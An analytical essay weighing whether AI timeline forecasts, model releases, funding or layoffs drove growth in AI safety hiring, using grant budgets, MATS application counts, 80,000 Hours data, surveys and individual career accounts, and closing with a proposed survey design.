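The two budgets also give a rough price for a year of safety work. The think tank's analyst cost about $100,000 a year. If AI Futures Project's range reflects the cost of five extra people from mid-2025, each would cost about $370,000 a year, including overheads. At those prices, the extra $111 million that Open Philanthropy gave to technical safety in 2025 would pay for between 300 and 1,100 person-years of work. McAleese counted about 600 technical staff in the whole field. The number of new jobs must be well below 1,100, because some grants run for several years and some pay for computing rather than salaries. Even so, a budget increase of this size could by itself account for most of the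 field's growth.

### Too few people to give the money away

By 2026 money was no longer the main limit at Coefficient Giving. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, and only a tiny number of advisers who can find and check projects for them. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, enough to pay dozens or hundreds of people. When Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, the money that person would have directed usually stays in an account for another year.

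If AI 2027 persuaded one capable person to become a grantmaker, that person's grants could create more safety jobs than the AI Futures Project has.

Some readers of the post doubted that good grantmakers were so hard to find. One of them, who has sometimes made grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, could immediately name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. He wrote that the fund hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars, and that they use common sense to choose groups that seem good and short of money. He argued that either this method works and Coefficient Giving could copy it, or the fund is doing harm. He also complained that organisations plead for applicants and then reject thousands of clever people, so he had stopped urging his friends to apply.

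A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that some of these groups wanted a wider mix of donors, some could use the money well but not as well as others could, and some were waiting for staff to reassess them. The second reason means that some money goes unspent by choice. On experience, the grantmaker said that several successful recruits had come straight from university. Another commenter answered that they had all been to Harvard or Oxford.

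The shortage of staff has also changed who can get a grant. Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls for proposals so that staff could look for founders and help them start organisations it thinks are missing. People with modest projects may therefore have found it harder to get its money, in a year when the total was tripling. EA Funds (2026) is trying to fill that gap with a Transformative AI Fund that anyone can apply to at any time, because it thinks large grants to established organisations depend on earlier small ones. It also thinks funding now is worthwhile even if much more money is coming.

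Pay still matters in senior hiring. Berger wrote that some of the people Coefficient Giving tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year on safety teams at AI companies, and think they would be about equally useful there. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to budget for higher salaries. Someone already convinced by a forecast may still need a better offer before moving.

### Whether the money carried the forecasts

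Funders read forecasts too, so the forecasts may have affected people who never read them by changing how much money was available. If AI 2027 had persuaded Good Ventures to double its spending, every new job would seem to result from the larger budget, and a career changer could truthfully give the job offer as the reason for moving. The stated reasons, sorted by date, give this idea limited support.

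| When | Funder and decision | Stated reasons | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 6 March 2025 | Open Philanthropy invites bids for at least $40 million | Better models, earlier spending too slow, researchers' general expectations | Releases, older plans, older forecasts |
| By September 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund gives $1.44 million to AI Futures Project | None announced | Probably the forecast |
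| Autumn 2025 | Astral Codex Ten gives $30,000 for EU scenarios | Reception of AI 2027 | Forecast |
| May 2026 | Coefficient Giving expects to give about $1 billion for AI | Mythos Preview, AI company staff's expectations, shorter timelines | Releases and forecasts |
| August 2026 | Coefficient Giving commits $352 million in a month | Shorter timelines, better models, AI companies' revenue, daily use, expected new donors | Releases and forecasts, donor growth |

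Every row includes some kind of forecast, although for the Survival and Flourishing Fund that is a guess. The 2025 forecasts are the stated reason for only the $30,000. Stated reasons are imperfect evidence, because a funder may find it easier to defend a grant by pointing to an AI model everyone can try than to a story about 2027.

Coefficient Giving's other budgets suggest a cause other than short AI timelines. EA Funds reports that Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to charities recommended by GiveWell, which mostly work on global health, from $175 million to $1 billion because it expected more funding in future. Short timelines don't obviously explain that increase. Coefficient Giving is also growing its farm animal work. Part of the increase in AI funding would probably have happened without short timelines, since a donor who plans to spend a fortune within a lifetime has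 to speed up at some point.

However, some of that expected money would come from the AI boom, which Coefficient Giving thinks will produce a surge of new philanthropy. If it does, AI companies' products will have funded safety work by making people rich, whether or not those products made anyone worry about AI.

Dated budget papers would be the best evidence for telling the explanations apart. If Open Philanthropy raised a budget between April and December 2025 and its internal papers cited METR or AI 2027, the forecasts had an effect through funding. If its 2024 papers already contained the same increase, the forecasts didn't cause it. It would also help to compare training programmes that added places in 2025 with similar ones that didn't. If the forecasts worked only through funders, hiring should have risen only where places did. If they influenced people directly, programmes of a fixed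 size should have seen stronger applicants and fewer refused offers, and more people should have started safety work without pay.

Senior vacancies are another test, because in those jobs persuading one more person does lead to one more hire. If the forecasts had convinced many experienced people, those jobs should have become easier to fill after spring 2025. In May 2026, more than a year after AI 2027 was published, Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for its grantmaking jobs because too few people had applied. It was trying to fill more jobs than before, which weakens the test, but there is no sign here that the forecasts had produced a surplus of experienced recruits.

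## What application numbers show when set against the calendar

If a forecast or a new model moved many people towards safety work, applications to training programmes should have risen soon afterwards. But few programmes publish the dated counts needed to check this. The best series of counts comes from MATS, a research fellowship, and runs from spring 2024 to January 2026.

### The MATS series

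MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives completed applications for cohorts 6 to 10. It is one of 31 analyses, dated 10 May 2026, meant to improve the selection of fellows for that autumn. They are unsigned and sit on a general hosting service rather than MATS's website. But MATS (2026), the overview of the set, draws on application records, mentors' evaluations and an alumni survey, which an outsider would be unlikely to have. The total of 1,454 applications for cohort 8 is also consistent with MATS's other statements. MATS's *Summer 2025* gives 98 fellows for that cohort, or 6.7% of applications, and Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, put the share at 6.5–7% in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast.

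The figures are almost certainly MATS's own, but they come from working notes that contain mistakes. For example, the text describes the share of applicants with doctorates as shrinking modestly, while the table shows it rising from 20% to 28% over four cohorts and then dropping to 8%.

Most of the application windows come from MATS's announcements. *Program Overview* (MATS, 2024) gives a deadline of 24 March 2024 for cohort 6, later extended to 7 April. MATS took applications for cohort 7 that autumn (MATS, 2024) and opened applications for cohort 8 on 19 March 2025 (MATS, 2025), the day METR published its paper. For cohort 9, MATS announced a deadline but no opening date. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Summer 2026 Program* preserves a copy of MATS's page with the dates for cohort 10. The dates for cohort 11, the first in autumn, appear on a MATS page wrongly titled *Summer 2022*. MATS doesn't seem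 to have published the number of applications for cohort 11 or for cohort 12, which closed applications in September (MATS, 2026).

| Cohort | Programme | Application window | Completed applications | Forecasts and releases around the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Summer 2024 | Until 7 April 2024 | 1,184 | |
| 7 | Winter 2024–25 | 11 September to 6 October 2024 | 878 | o1-preview (12 September) |
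| 8 | Summer 2025 | 19 March to 18 April 2025 | 1,454 | METR's paper (19 March), *AI 2027* (3 April), o3 (16 April) |
| 9 | Winter 2026 | Until 2 October 2025 | 1,296 | Video on *AI 2027* (9 July), GPT-5 (7 August) |
| 10 | Summer 2026 | 16 December 2025 to 18 January 2026 | 2,210 | Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November), later dates from the authors of *AI 2027* (31 December) |
| 11 | Autumn 2026 | 12 May to 7 June 2026 | Unpublished | Earlier dates from the same authors (April), Claude Mythos Preview (7 April) |
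| 12 | Winter 2027 | Until 6 September 2026 | Unpublished | Attack on Hugging Face (July), GPT-6 Astra (3 September) |

Some people applied outside these windows. MATS ran an early round for cohort 8 that closed on 24 November 2024 (MATS, 2024), so part of that cohort's total probably predates both forecasts. Neel Nanda, who takes his own group of fellows, also sets separate deadlines. His applications for cohort 8 had closed by 19 March, and those for cohort 9 closed on 29 August (Nanda, 2025, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*). His applications for cohort 10 were open by 24 November, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and closed on 23 December (MATS, 2025). MATS's total for cohort 10 includes his applicants.

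### Summer against summer, winter against winter

Winter cohorts seem to draw fewer applicants than summer ones, probably because students are free in summer. Cohort 7 had 26% fewer than cohort 6, and cohort 9 had 11% fewer than cohort 8. Comparing each cohort with the previous one in the same season is therefore safer.

| Comparison | Change in completed applications | Time between deadlines |
|---|---|---|
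| Cohort 8 on cohort 6 (summer) | +23% | 12 months |
| Cohort 9 on cohort 7 (winter) | +48% | 12 months |
| Cohort 10 on cohort 8 (summer) | +52% | 9 months |

Taken at face value, the figures show that growth sped up after the spring of 2025. The last row understates the change because it covers only nine months, and a 52% rise in that time is about 75% a year.

There are reasons to be careful with these growth figures, whatever caused the growth. Programmes that run in the same season can take applications at different times of year. People applied to cohort 8 in spring and to cohort 10 over Christmas and New Year, when some have free time and others don't check their email. The winter comparison starts from cohort 7, which had the fewest applications in the series, so the growth after it looks larger. From cohort 6 to cohort 9, a period of 18 months that includes both forecasts, applications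 rose by only 9%, although that compares a winter programme with a summer one.

Some of these applicants had also been interested for a long time. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 567 cohort 10 applicants who said they had applied before and 1,633 new ones, after removing duplicates and a few blank answers. The release of Claude Opus 4.5 may have prompted someone MATS turned down in 2024 to try again, but it can't have created their interest.

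MATS hasn't published the share of returning applicants for cohort 8, so the growth in new applicants is uncertain. If everyone in cohort 8 was new, the number of new applicants rose by 12%. If 26% were returning, as in cohort 10, it rose by 52%. The returning share was probably lower in cohort 8, because fewer people had been through an earlier round by then. If it was 15%, for example, the rise would be 32%.

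### Two ways of counting an application

A bigger problem is that the totals for cohorts 8 and 10 probably don't count the same thing.

Applicants to cohort 8 filled in a general form, then answered questions set by the mentors they wanted to work with, which MATS warned could be quite hard. For the most recent programme at the time, Kidd put the acceptance rate at about 4–5% of those who filled in the first form and 6.5–7% of those who completed the mentor applications. The 98 fellows are 6.7% of 1,454, so 1,454 must be the number of people who completed the mentor applications. Coefficient Giving's range of 4–7% for MATS probably comes from the same two ways of counting.

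In cohort 10, MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time. Applicants filled in a first form, a language model screened out those who clearly fell short, and a scoring system chose who could apply to mentors. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* starts from 2,203 people who filled in the first form, of whom only 804 went on to apply to mentors. The 2,203 matches the 2,210 applications in the series once seven duplicates are removed, so the applications in the series are first forms.

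Kidd's percentages allow a rough comparison on the same basis. If 98 fellows were 4–5% of the people who filled in the first form for cohort 8, about 1,960 to 2,450 people filled it in. Cohort 10's 2,203 would then be anywhere from 10% lower to 12% higher, rather than 52% higher.

The estimate depends on percentages that Kidd gave from memory, and he didn't name the cohort. But the arithmetic fits cohort 8 well, and restoring the published growth would require a first-form rate of about 6.7%, which would mean that nobody dropped out between the first form and the mentors' questions. Comparing only people who completed every step isn't possible, because MATS stopped 1,399 of cohort 10's applicants before they could apply to mentors.

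Comparisons among cohorts 6 to 9 are safer because all of them asked applicants to do work for particular mentors. They are still imperfect, because MATS had already centralised part of the review in cohort 9, and MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* has to combine answers from forms that were built differently.

### What each explanation predicts

The rival explanations make different predictions for at least some of the windows.

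| Cohort | If forecasts drive applications | If releases drive them | If places drive them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A rise, mostly late in the window | A rise after DeepSeek's R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A small rise at most | +23% |
| 9 | The largest rise, once the scenario and the video had spread | A rise after GPT-5 | A small rise at most | +48% |
| 10 | Slower growth, because the authors moved their dates later | A large rise after Claude Opus 4.5 | A rise of about a fifth | +52% as published, roughly none on first forms |
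| 11 | A rise, because the authors moved their dates earlier | A rise after Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | More places in the year, but applicants spread over three cohorts | Unpublished |

If people had responded to the forecasts straight away, applications to cohort 8 should have risen a lot, because its application window opened when METR's paper came out and *AI 2027* was published halfway through. But cohort 8 had the smallest rise of the three, so an immediate response to the forecasts doesn't explain the growth in applications.

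A quick effect on applications was never very likely. MATS wanted applicants to know as much about AI safety as someone who had taken an introductory course, and generally to have done technical research at postgraduate level. Someone who first heard of AI safety from *AI 2027* on 3 April had 15 days to catch up and answer the mentors' questions. If most people needed several months, the effect would appear in cohort 9, where applications did rise more. That rise is consistent with the forecasts having had an influence, but the delay was chosen to fit the result, and GPT-5, which came out in the same months, may also have contributed.

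Cohort 10 is the most useful window, because the forecasts and the releases pointed in different directions. Claude Opus 4.5 was new and impressing programmers, while the *AI 2027* forecast moved to later dates on 31 December. Kidd discussed those dates in his interview a few days later, with two weeks left to apply. He gave 2033 as his central estimate for AGI, with about a 20% chance by 2028. An applicant following the subject closely would have heard that AGI was a little further off than the scenario suggested.

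The published count still rose by 52%, which contradicts the idea that applicants follow the latest forecast dates and agrees with the idea that they follow releases. When only first forms are counted, applications barely changed, which contradicts the release idea and is consistent with the forecast idea. Because the result depends on how an application is defined, it is weak evidence for either. METR also complicated the message by publishing its long horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 three days after the window opened, and probably few applicants followed the forecast revisions at all.

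Cohort 7 also counts against the release explanation, but only mildly. OpenAI released o1-preview the day after that cohort's application window opened, and the cohort received the fewest applications of the five. The evidence is weak because the series has no earlier winter cohort to compare it with, and most people didn't notice what o1-preview could do.

The number of places predicts less about applications, because funding a fellowship doesn't make more people want it, except by improving their odds. When MATS was raising money for 2026, Kidd wrote that it wanted to expand from about 100 fellows per cohort to 120 and add a third programme each year. Going from 98 fellows to 120 is a 22% increase, which is far below the published growth in applications but above the growth on first forms. Almost any number of applicants would be consistent with the claim that money sets the pace, though,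 because MATS made 126 offers for cohort 10 and could have filled its places several times over from the 804 applicants who reached the mentors.

By the career calculation, a near date should also increase the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree, because it makes a short fellowship more attractive than a doctorate. That share fell from 44% in cohort 6 to 38% in cohort 7, 36% in cohort 8 and 35% in cohort 9, while the doctoral share rose from 20% to 24%, 27% and 28%. This would fit the other half of the calculation, in which near dates favour people who need little retraining. But both trends began before spring 2025 and slowed after cohort 7, so the forecasts don't seem to have strengthened them. The published shares for cohort 10 add up to only 75%, so the sudden drop to 8% with doctorates is more likely to come from the new form than from the applicants.

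MATS's records may contain more specific evidence. AI Futures Project has mentored fellows there since at least cohort 8, and MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a group whose projects would build on *AI 2027*. If the scenario brought people to MATS, many of them would presumably have asked to work with its authors, but MATS has not published the number of applications to each mentor.

### Advising applications at 80,000 Hours

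The advising service at 80,000 Hours received 909 applications in 2020, 2,193 in 2021, 5,663 in 2022, 7,949 in 2023 and 9,444 in 2024. The 19% rise in 2024 was the smallest percentage increase of the four. These figures end before either forecast appeared, so they are mainly useful as a baseline.

Advertising could also explain the growth at 80,000 Hours, which spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and sponsored YouTube videos in the two and a half years to mid-2025. Between 2022 and 2024, applications for its advice rose by 67%, newsletter subscribers by 102% and website visits by 44%. Applications therefore grew roughly in line with the audience, as would be expected if advertising had brought in more people of much the same kind.

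In the second quarter of 2025, 80,000 Hours concluded that the advertisements weren't attracting its most promising users cheaply enough, and cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million. It had also become more selective about applicants, which reduced the number of advice calls by about 20%.

Advertising fell just as the video on *AI 2027* came out, so the video could have had an effect even if the number of applications stayed flat in 2025. 80,000 Hours doesn't appear to have published application numbers for 2025 or 2026. Its latest update gives a target of roughly 300 calls for the first quarter of 2026, but the number of calls depends on how many advisers it employs. It held fewer calls in 2024 than in 2023, though 1,500 more people applied.

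Clicks on its job board rose by 23% in 2024, to about 962,000. They fell short of the organisation's target in the last quarter of 2025, which the team attributed to its focus on a new personalised version of the board.

### Other programmes

Dated counts are scarcer elsewhere. Kidd believed that applications to BlueDot's courses were growing by about 370% a year, and he credited its marketing. Taken literally, that is almost a fivefold increase each year, which he thought couldn't last. He gave no totals or dates, so the figure can't be compared with the dates of the forecasts. BlueDot's figures would be the most useful to have, because its courses are for beginners, who are the people most likely to have applied because of a widely read scenario.

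Kidd recalled that the Anthropic Fellows programme accepted about 2% of applicants, again without giving a count. SPAR and ARENA, two other training programmes, don't seem to have published dated series of application numbers. For 2025, its record year, GovAI reports the number of fellowship participants, which measures places rather than applications.

Kidd estimated that applications to MATS were growing by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year, depending on the method, and compared this with McAleese's estimate of about 25% growth for the field. He attributed the gap to employers' high standards and perhaps a shortage of founders. His range includes the increases from cohort 7 to cohort 8 (66%) and from cohort 7 to cohort 9 (48%), but not the 23% increase between the first two summers.

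His advice to candidates also helps explain why applications grow faster than the field. He encouraged them to apply to other programmes as well, and named half a dozen. If each person applies to more programmes every year, every programme's count can rise even if no new people apply.

### Other causes of a rise

Applying to MATS has become easier. In cohort 6, some mentors set problems that took up to about ten hours, and that cohort's total probably counts only people who did that work. The first form for cohort 10 took one to two hours. For cohort 11, MATS let returning summer applicants autofill the form with their earlier answers, which should raise the number of repeat applications again.

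In January 2026 Kidd said that MATS had only just started to advertise. It had sponsored podcasts and NeurIPS, the large machine-learning conference held each December, and he expected this to keep applications growing. Earlier, MATS had used cheaper channels, such as a notice to a theoretical computer science mailing list on 31 March 2025 (MATS 2025). Cohort 10 was therefore the first in the series with a sizeable marketing effort, and that effort began within weeks of the release of Claude Opus 4.5.

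The stipend was $12,000 in both cohort 7 and cohort 8, so better pay doesn't explain the rise in applications between them. Pay may matter for later cohorts. MATS (2026) offered $5,000 a month for cohort 11, along with new tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations, and the stipend for cohort 12 was $6,400.

**Layoffs.** The US government cut many jobs in early 2025, as cohort 8 was applying, and technology companies laid off staff throughout the year. People who lose a job apply for more things, whatever they think about AGI. Laid-off officials would mostly have chosen the policy tracks. In cohort 10, 445 people selected Policy & Strategy and 1,683 selected Empirical, with some choosing both, so officials can't account for most of the total. Laid-off programmers would have chosen Empirical, and the published figures don't distinguish programmers who were worried about AI from those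 who were out of work.

Language models make it quicker to apply for anything. MATS forbids applicants to use them unless a test allows it, and it checks submissions with software that detects AI-written text. The analysis of cohort 10 found that reviewers were in effect marking down such text and recommended a clearer policy, so at least some applicants were ignoring the rule. Hopeless applications don't appear to have surged, since 90% passed the first screen, but that screen was a language model and may have been too lenient. AI-written applications also weaken the release explanation, because a better model could raise application numbers by writing the applications, without making anyone more worried.

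### Why five totals can't settle the cause

Suppose that the number of applications $A_c$ in cohort $c$ depends on a steady trend, the season, and the strength of forecasts, releases and places at the time:

$$\ln A_c = a + g\,t_c + w\,W_c + f\,F_c + r\,R_c + p\,P_c$$

Here $t_c$ is the date of the deadline, $W_c$ is 1 for a winter cohort and 0 otherwise, and $F_c$, $R_c$ and $P_c$ measure forecasts, releases and places. Even if we could measure those three, the equation would have six unknown coefficients and only five totals to fit. Infinitely many combinations of coefficients would fit perfectly, including some in which forecasts explain all of the change in applications and some in which they explain none. Changes in application forms, advertising and layoffs would add more unknowns.

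A much simpler version with only the trend and the season already fits quite well. In the best fit, applications grow by 42% a year and winter cohorts are about a third smaller than summer ones.

| Cohort | Published count | Steady trend with a winter dip | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,184 | 1,121 | +6% |
| 7 | 878 | 896 | −2% |
| 8 | 1,454 | 1,613 | −10% |
| 9 | 1,296 | 1,270 | +2% |
| 10 | 2,210 | 2,105 | +5% |

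This model includes no events. The cohort furthest from the line is cohort 8, whose window included METR's paper, *AI 2027* and o3, and it falls below the line. The totals can therefore be explained without a forecast or a release, but this doesn't prove that the events had no effect. A model with three coefficients will nearly always fit five points closely, and this line depends on cohort 10's doubtful count. Without cohort 10, the trend is 34% a year.

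The apparent acceleration is also weak evidence. The same-season rises of 23%, 48% and 52% are in ascending order, but three unrelated numbers would be in that order one time in six.

Data from more cohorts will help only slowly. MATS expected cohort 11 to be at least as large as cohort 10, but the two are hard to compare because cohort 11 was in a new season and had new tracks. By May 2026 the forecasts, the releases and the money all favoured growth, so a rise would not have shown which of them caused it.

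Finer data from the same cohorts would help more. MATS presumably knows the day each person submitted a form. A jump in new forms in the days after 3 April 2025, beyond the usual rush before a deadline, would be much better evidence than any total that *AI 2027* affected applications, and so would a dip after 31 December. The first form for cohort 10 also asked people about their motivation. The more than 2,000 answers were collected within weeks of both a major release and a major revision of the forecasts, and MATS could easily count how many mention either.

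## What people who changed career say moved them

Application totals don't show why people applied. The most relevant attempt to ask them since spring 2025 is a set of interviews posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026. The interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals who were seriously trying to get into AI safety, and to seven people who run organisations or handle hiring and talent in the field. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, in areas including technology, law, government and healthcare.

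They cited concern about catastrophic risks from AI, a wish to use their experience on something that matters, and a sense of responsibility that had grown with parenthood, seniority or working close to the technology. Five interviewees also said that public discussion of AI risk was reaching professionals outside the existing community just as job cuts in government, non-profits and big technology companies were leaving experienced people looking for work.

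None of the reported motives is a particular forecast or model. The interviewers didn't break down "public discussion", which could include AI 2027, news about ChatGPT, or warnings from AI companies.

At least three of these people had left stable, well-paid jobs to act on their motives, and most had spent hundreds of hours on courses, conferences and applications. One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. At that pace, someone who started applying the day AI 2027 came out would have begun work in December 2025.

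The sample is skewed, though. Most of the professionals came forward after reading the interviewers' earlier article about hiring in AI safety, and people who had found a job quickly had less reason to respond. The interviewers also didn't separate people who had found work in the field from those still trying. Their findings are better evidence of why people try to enter the field than of what gets them hired.

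Far more people try to move into AI safety than get hired. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Seven of the professionals had come to feel that carrying on was unsustainable, and five had started building something of their own.

### What the surveys asked

The largest relevant survey is about effective altruism rather than AI safety. In 2024 its organisers asked more than 2,000 people where they had first heard of the movement, allowing one answer, and which factors had been important in getting them involved, allowing several. Personal contacts were the most common answer to the first question, at 17.9%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 15.8% and books, articles or blog posts at 12.7%. The answers the organisers report are all channels, such as friends, organisations, podcasts and local groups, and none is a forecast or a model release. Someone moved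 by AI 2027 would have had to choose articles, or 80,000 Hours if they had watched the video.

The EA Survey 2024 was also too early to record any effect of METR's paper. According to *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (2024), the organisers planned to close it on 31 December, 11 weeks before METR published the paper.

When the organisers left out respondents who had reached the survey through 80,000 Hours, the share who had first heard of the movement there fell from 15.8% to 11.5%. The same check for the blog Astral Codex Ten cut its share from 8.4% to 4.6%. So a survey about AI 2027 that circulated mainly on the scenario's website could easily make the scenario look almost twice as influential as it was.

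Surveys of people interested in AI safety are smaller and older. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* covers two of them. In one, from early 2021, the non-profit AI Safety Support asked people what information they lacked, what would help them, and why they weren't working on AI safety. In the other, 61 people connected with an introductory course described their next steps, and most planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship. Neither survey asked what had first moved people toward AI safety.

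Someone who worked on the 2021 survey later estimated that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. The estimate was based on when the responses arrived, so it didn't rely on anyone's memory.

A third survey, *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety*, came closer to the right question. The organisers asked people already engaged with the subject where they first came across it, what they thought at the time, and which arguments convinced them now. They expected about 100 responses, mostly from effective altruism and AI safety groups. This is probably the survey of 70 people that a commenter on the *Analysis* summed up as "what converted you". It was about arguments, and it took place before either forecast existed.

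BlueDot and MATS surveyed people after they had taken part in a programme. Of the roughly 330 people on BlueDot's 2022 alignment course, 18 were already working on AI safety when it began, and 123 were doing so about full time by 2024. BlueDot compared their answers with the career plans they had given in 2022 and estimated that 20 of the 105 newcomers (19%) wouldn't have been in the field without the course. That is nearly twice the 10% that 80,000 Hours uses as an illustration. This method is better than asking people to remember their old plans, but it measures the effect of the course, not what had already led them to sign up.

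MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, after both forecasts. According to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, the 123 responses cover where people work, how they think MATS helped them, their later funding and their publications. These are outcomes of the fellowship, not reasons for applying. Responding was voluntary, and successful alumni were more likely to respond.

The forum LessWrong runs a census of its users, but it doesn't specifically sample people who changed career. No student AI safety group seems to have published a survey of why its members joined. As far as published surveys show, nobody has asked career changers whether a forecast from 2025 moved them.

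### Accounts that credit a forecast

Mike gives AI 2027 the clearest credit, in *I Thought AI Extinction Risk Was Sci-Fi. Then I Read the Research*. He read the scenario in May 2025 and found it scary. Until then, he says, he had thought extinction sounded like science fiction, although ChatGPT had been available for two and a half years. He then read books on AI safety, took a course and studied research papers, and within about six months concluded that he needed to move his career into the field.

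But Mike didn't adopt the scenario's date. He thinks dangerous AI could arrive in the next 5 to 25 years, and within that range either the fellowship or the doctorate could be the better career choice. AI 2027 seems to have persuaded him that the danger was real, and the near date may have done little more than make the story worth reading. He also reprints METR's graph to support the claim that human-level AI is plausible, but it isn't part of his account of how he changed his mind.

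In *Musings on the AI Apocalypse*, a December 2025 blog post, AI 2027 is the second thing that changed the blogger's thinking. The first was agent mode, in which a model works through a coding task by itself. The blogger reasons that coding resembles a game with a clear winner, since the code either compiles and passes its tests or doesn't. Models could therefore learn from their own successful attempts, much as the Go program AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, even after developers had run out of human writing to train on. The blogger bases this argument about where AI is going on a product, and brings in the AI 2027 scenario afterward. The post expresses worry but doesn't describe a career move.

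METR's measurements seem to have changed at least one person's career plans. A LessWrong user with a background in the theory of idealised AI agents had suspected that much of the recent progress was illusory, and expected METR's time horizons to show this before they reached eight hours. After METR scored Claude Opus 4.6, the user conceded a bet, came to think very short timelines were more likely than not, and turned towards research that would give results sooner and jobs with more influence over the near future.

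That is the response the career calculation predicts, although the user added that this one measurement wasn't the main reason for the change. The user already followed the subject closely, and a count of people entering the field would probably miss their change of direction.

### Accounts that credit something else

*Pulling the Fire Alarm* (2026) is the best account from someone moved by AI releases rather than forecasts. The software engineer who wrote it had first considered acting more than three years earlier, around the time of GPT-4. One reason the engineer lists is having been told at work, by summer 2026, to stop writing code by hand. Others include a model that its developer had partly withheld as too dangerous, a claimed solution to the Jacobian conjecture (a famous problem in algebra), what was evidently the attack on Hugging Face, and robot football. The list does not include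 any published forecast.

The engineer planned to keep the job, however, while spending spare time on advocacy, perhaps by starting a local campaign group, and quadrupling a small donation.

Short-timeline forecasts partly moved a software engineer in France, but he heard them in person, three years before AI 2027 was published. He read about AI risk on LessWrong in 2020, thought it important, and took a job at a start-up. In 2022 he quit to work on AI safety, partly because he had met people who expected AGI within five years. He didn't know whether they were right but thought the possibility worth taking seriously. In a later year-by-year summary of his views, he recorded a burnout and little change in his ideas for 2025.

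The date someone starts a job in AI safety can give a badly wrong idea of what moved them there. Jim became operations director at MATS on 3 June 2025, two months after AI 2027 appeared, so by date he would count as a new arrival in the period after the forecast (Jim 2025). But his account begins in 2022, when his son told him during bike rides and table tennis about effective altruism, the limits of ChatGPT, and the idea that saving for retirement might be pointless. Jim was then an urban planning consultant in his fifties. From late 2023 to the end of 2024 he spent about 740 hours on courses, conferences, job applications and conversations with around 140 people. He applied for another 27 jobs in the first four months of 2025 and received 50 rejections along the way.

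Jim is highly confident that he wouldn't have done any of it without those conversations. His son had told him about both a model release and a short-timeline forecast, so it is hard to tell which of them moved him. He also relied on free coaching from four organisations and on savings that let him work part time, which supports the view that money and places help people change career.

Layoffs made other people ready to hear about AI safety. In May 2026 a former Google employee posted a "Plea to the Laid-off" on LinkedIn, and 27 people booked calls within a day. According to *Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post*, the organiser had expected people who were already convinced, but many of the callers needed an introduction to AI safety. One caller was a father upset by the story of a teenager's suicide, and another wanted more fulfilling work. By July, LinkedIn had displayed the post about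 118,000 times, and it had led to at least five applications to BlueDot and one place on a security programme. Because the post was addressed to people who had lost their jobs, the response can't show how common layoffs are as a motive.

Alice Blair's story is the one that reached the press. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* retold a Forbes article in August 2025, when GPT-5 had just come out and many students were leaving university for AI start-ups. Blair had enrolled at MIT in 2023 and by then worked as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety. She told Forbes she was concerned that she "might not be alive to graduate because of AGI".

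Landymore doesn't say when she left, but it appears to have been in 2024, before both of the spring 2025 forecasts, so AI 2027 can't have prompted her decision. Her fear does support the broader claim that short timelines can move people, because she gave up a degree over a predicted date.

The same article quotes Nikola Jurkovic, who argued that if AI will automate your career by the end of the decade, each year at university shortens that career by a year. Landymore introduces him as a Harvard graduate who had been active in its AI safety club. Jurkovic had also worked on both of the spring forecasts, but the student the article is about had apparently left before either came out.

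### Why such accounts mislead

People tend to name the last vivid thing that happened before a decision. AI 2027 is a dramatic story with a title and a publication date, so it is much easier to remember than two years of conversations or a gradual loss of interest in one's job. Jim's 740 hours of preparation are on record because he counted them and wrote his story down in stages. A one-line answer in June 2025 would have left them out.

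Some accounts are also meant to persuade. Mike wrote his for sceptical readers, and a story about a former sceptic who read one alarming article suits that audience. Writing for them doesn't make the story untrue, but it would affect which details he included.

The most serious problem is that nobody asks the people who stayed where they were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 out of 200 career changers had read AI 2027 before deciding to move. This sounds impressive, but what it means depends on how many similar people read it and did nothing. If 50 out of 200 people who didn't move had also read it, the odds of moving were only slightly higher for readers:

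$$\frac{60/140}{50/150} \approx 1.3$$

If only 10 of them had read it, the ratio is much larger:

$$\frac{60/140}{10/190} \approx 8.1$$

Career changers say the same thing in both cases. Even the higher figure would overstate the effect, because people already worried about AI were more likely to read the scenario.

The few people who explain why they didn't move rarely say that they doubt the risk. One university teacher, in a discussion called *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines*, thought it likely that AI or something else would soon threaten humanity, but would keep teaching because they already had the job and family life they wanted. A reader of *Pulling the Fire Alarm* had considered taking a BlueDot course but expected no safety employer to want someone without a doctorate, a degree from a top university or a long career. A forecast can't do much to move people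 who are already convinced but think no one will hire them. Before 2025, Vael Gates interviewed nearly 100 AI researchers about safety. Some of them also felt unqualified, and only 39% had heard of AI alignment.

### A better question

A better survey would start from a list of people drawn up before spring 2025, such as everyone who had applied to a training programme or for career advice in 2024. It would include those who never moved and would put the same questions to everyone:

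1. In which month did you first spend ten hours or more on moving into AI safety? In which months did you first apply for a place or a job, and start paid safety work? Leave blank any that haven't happened.
2. Think of the three months before your first application or, if you never applied, the time you came closest. What changed in your life or your thinking? Please answer in your own words.
3. Which of these happened in those months? You read or watched a forecast of when AI would reach some ability (which one?). You used a new AI model (which one?). You read about a model you hadn't used. Someone you know talked to you about AI risk. You lost your job or expected to. Someone offered you a place, a grant or a job. Something else. None of these.
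4. For each one you chose, what would you have done without it? The same at the same time, the same within a year, the same but later, or something different?

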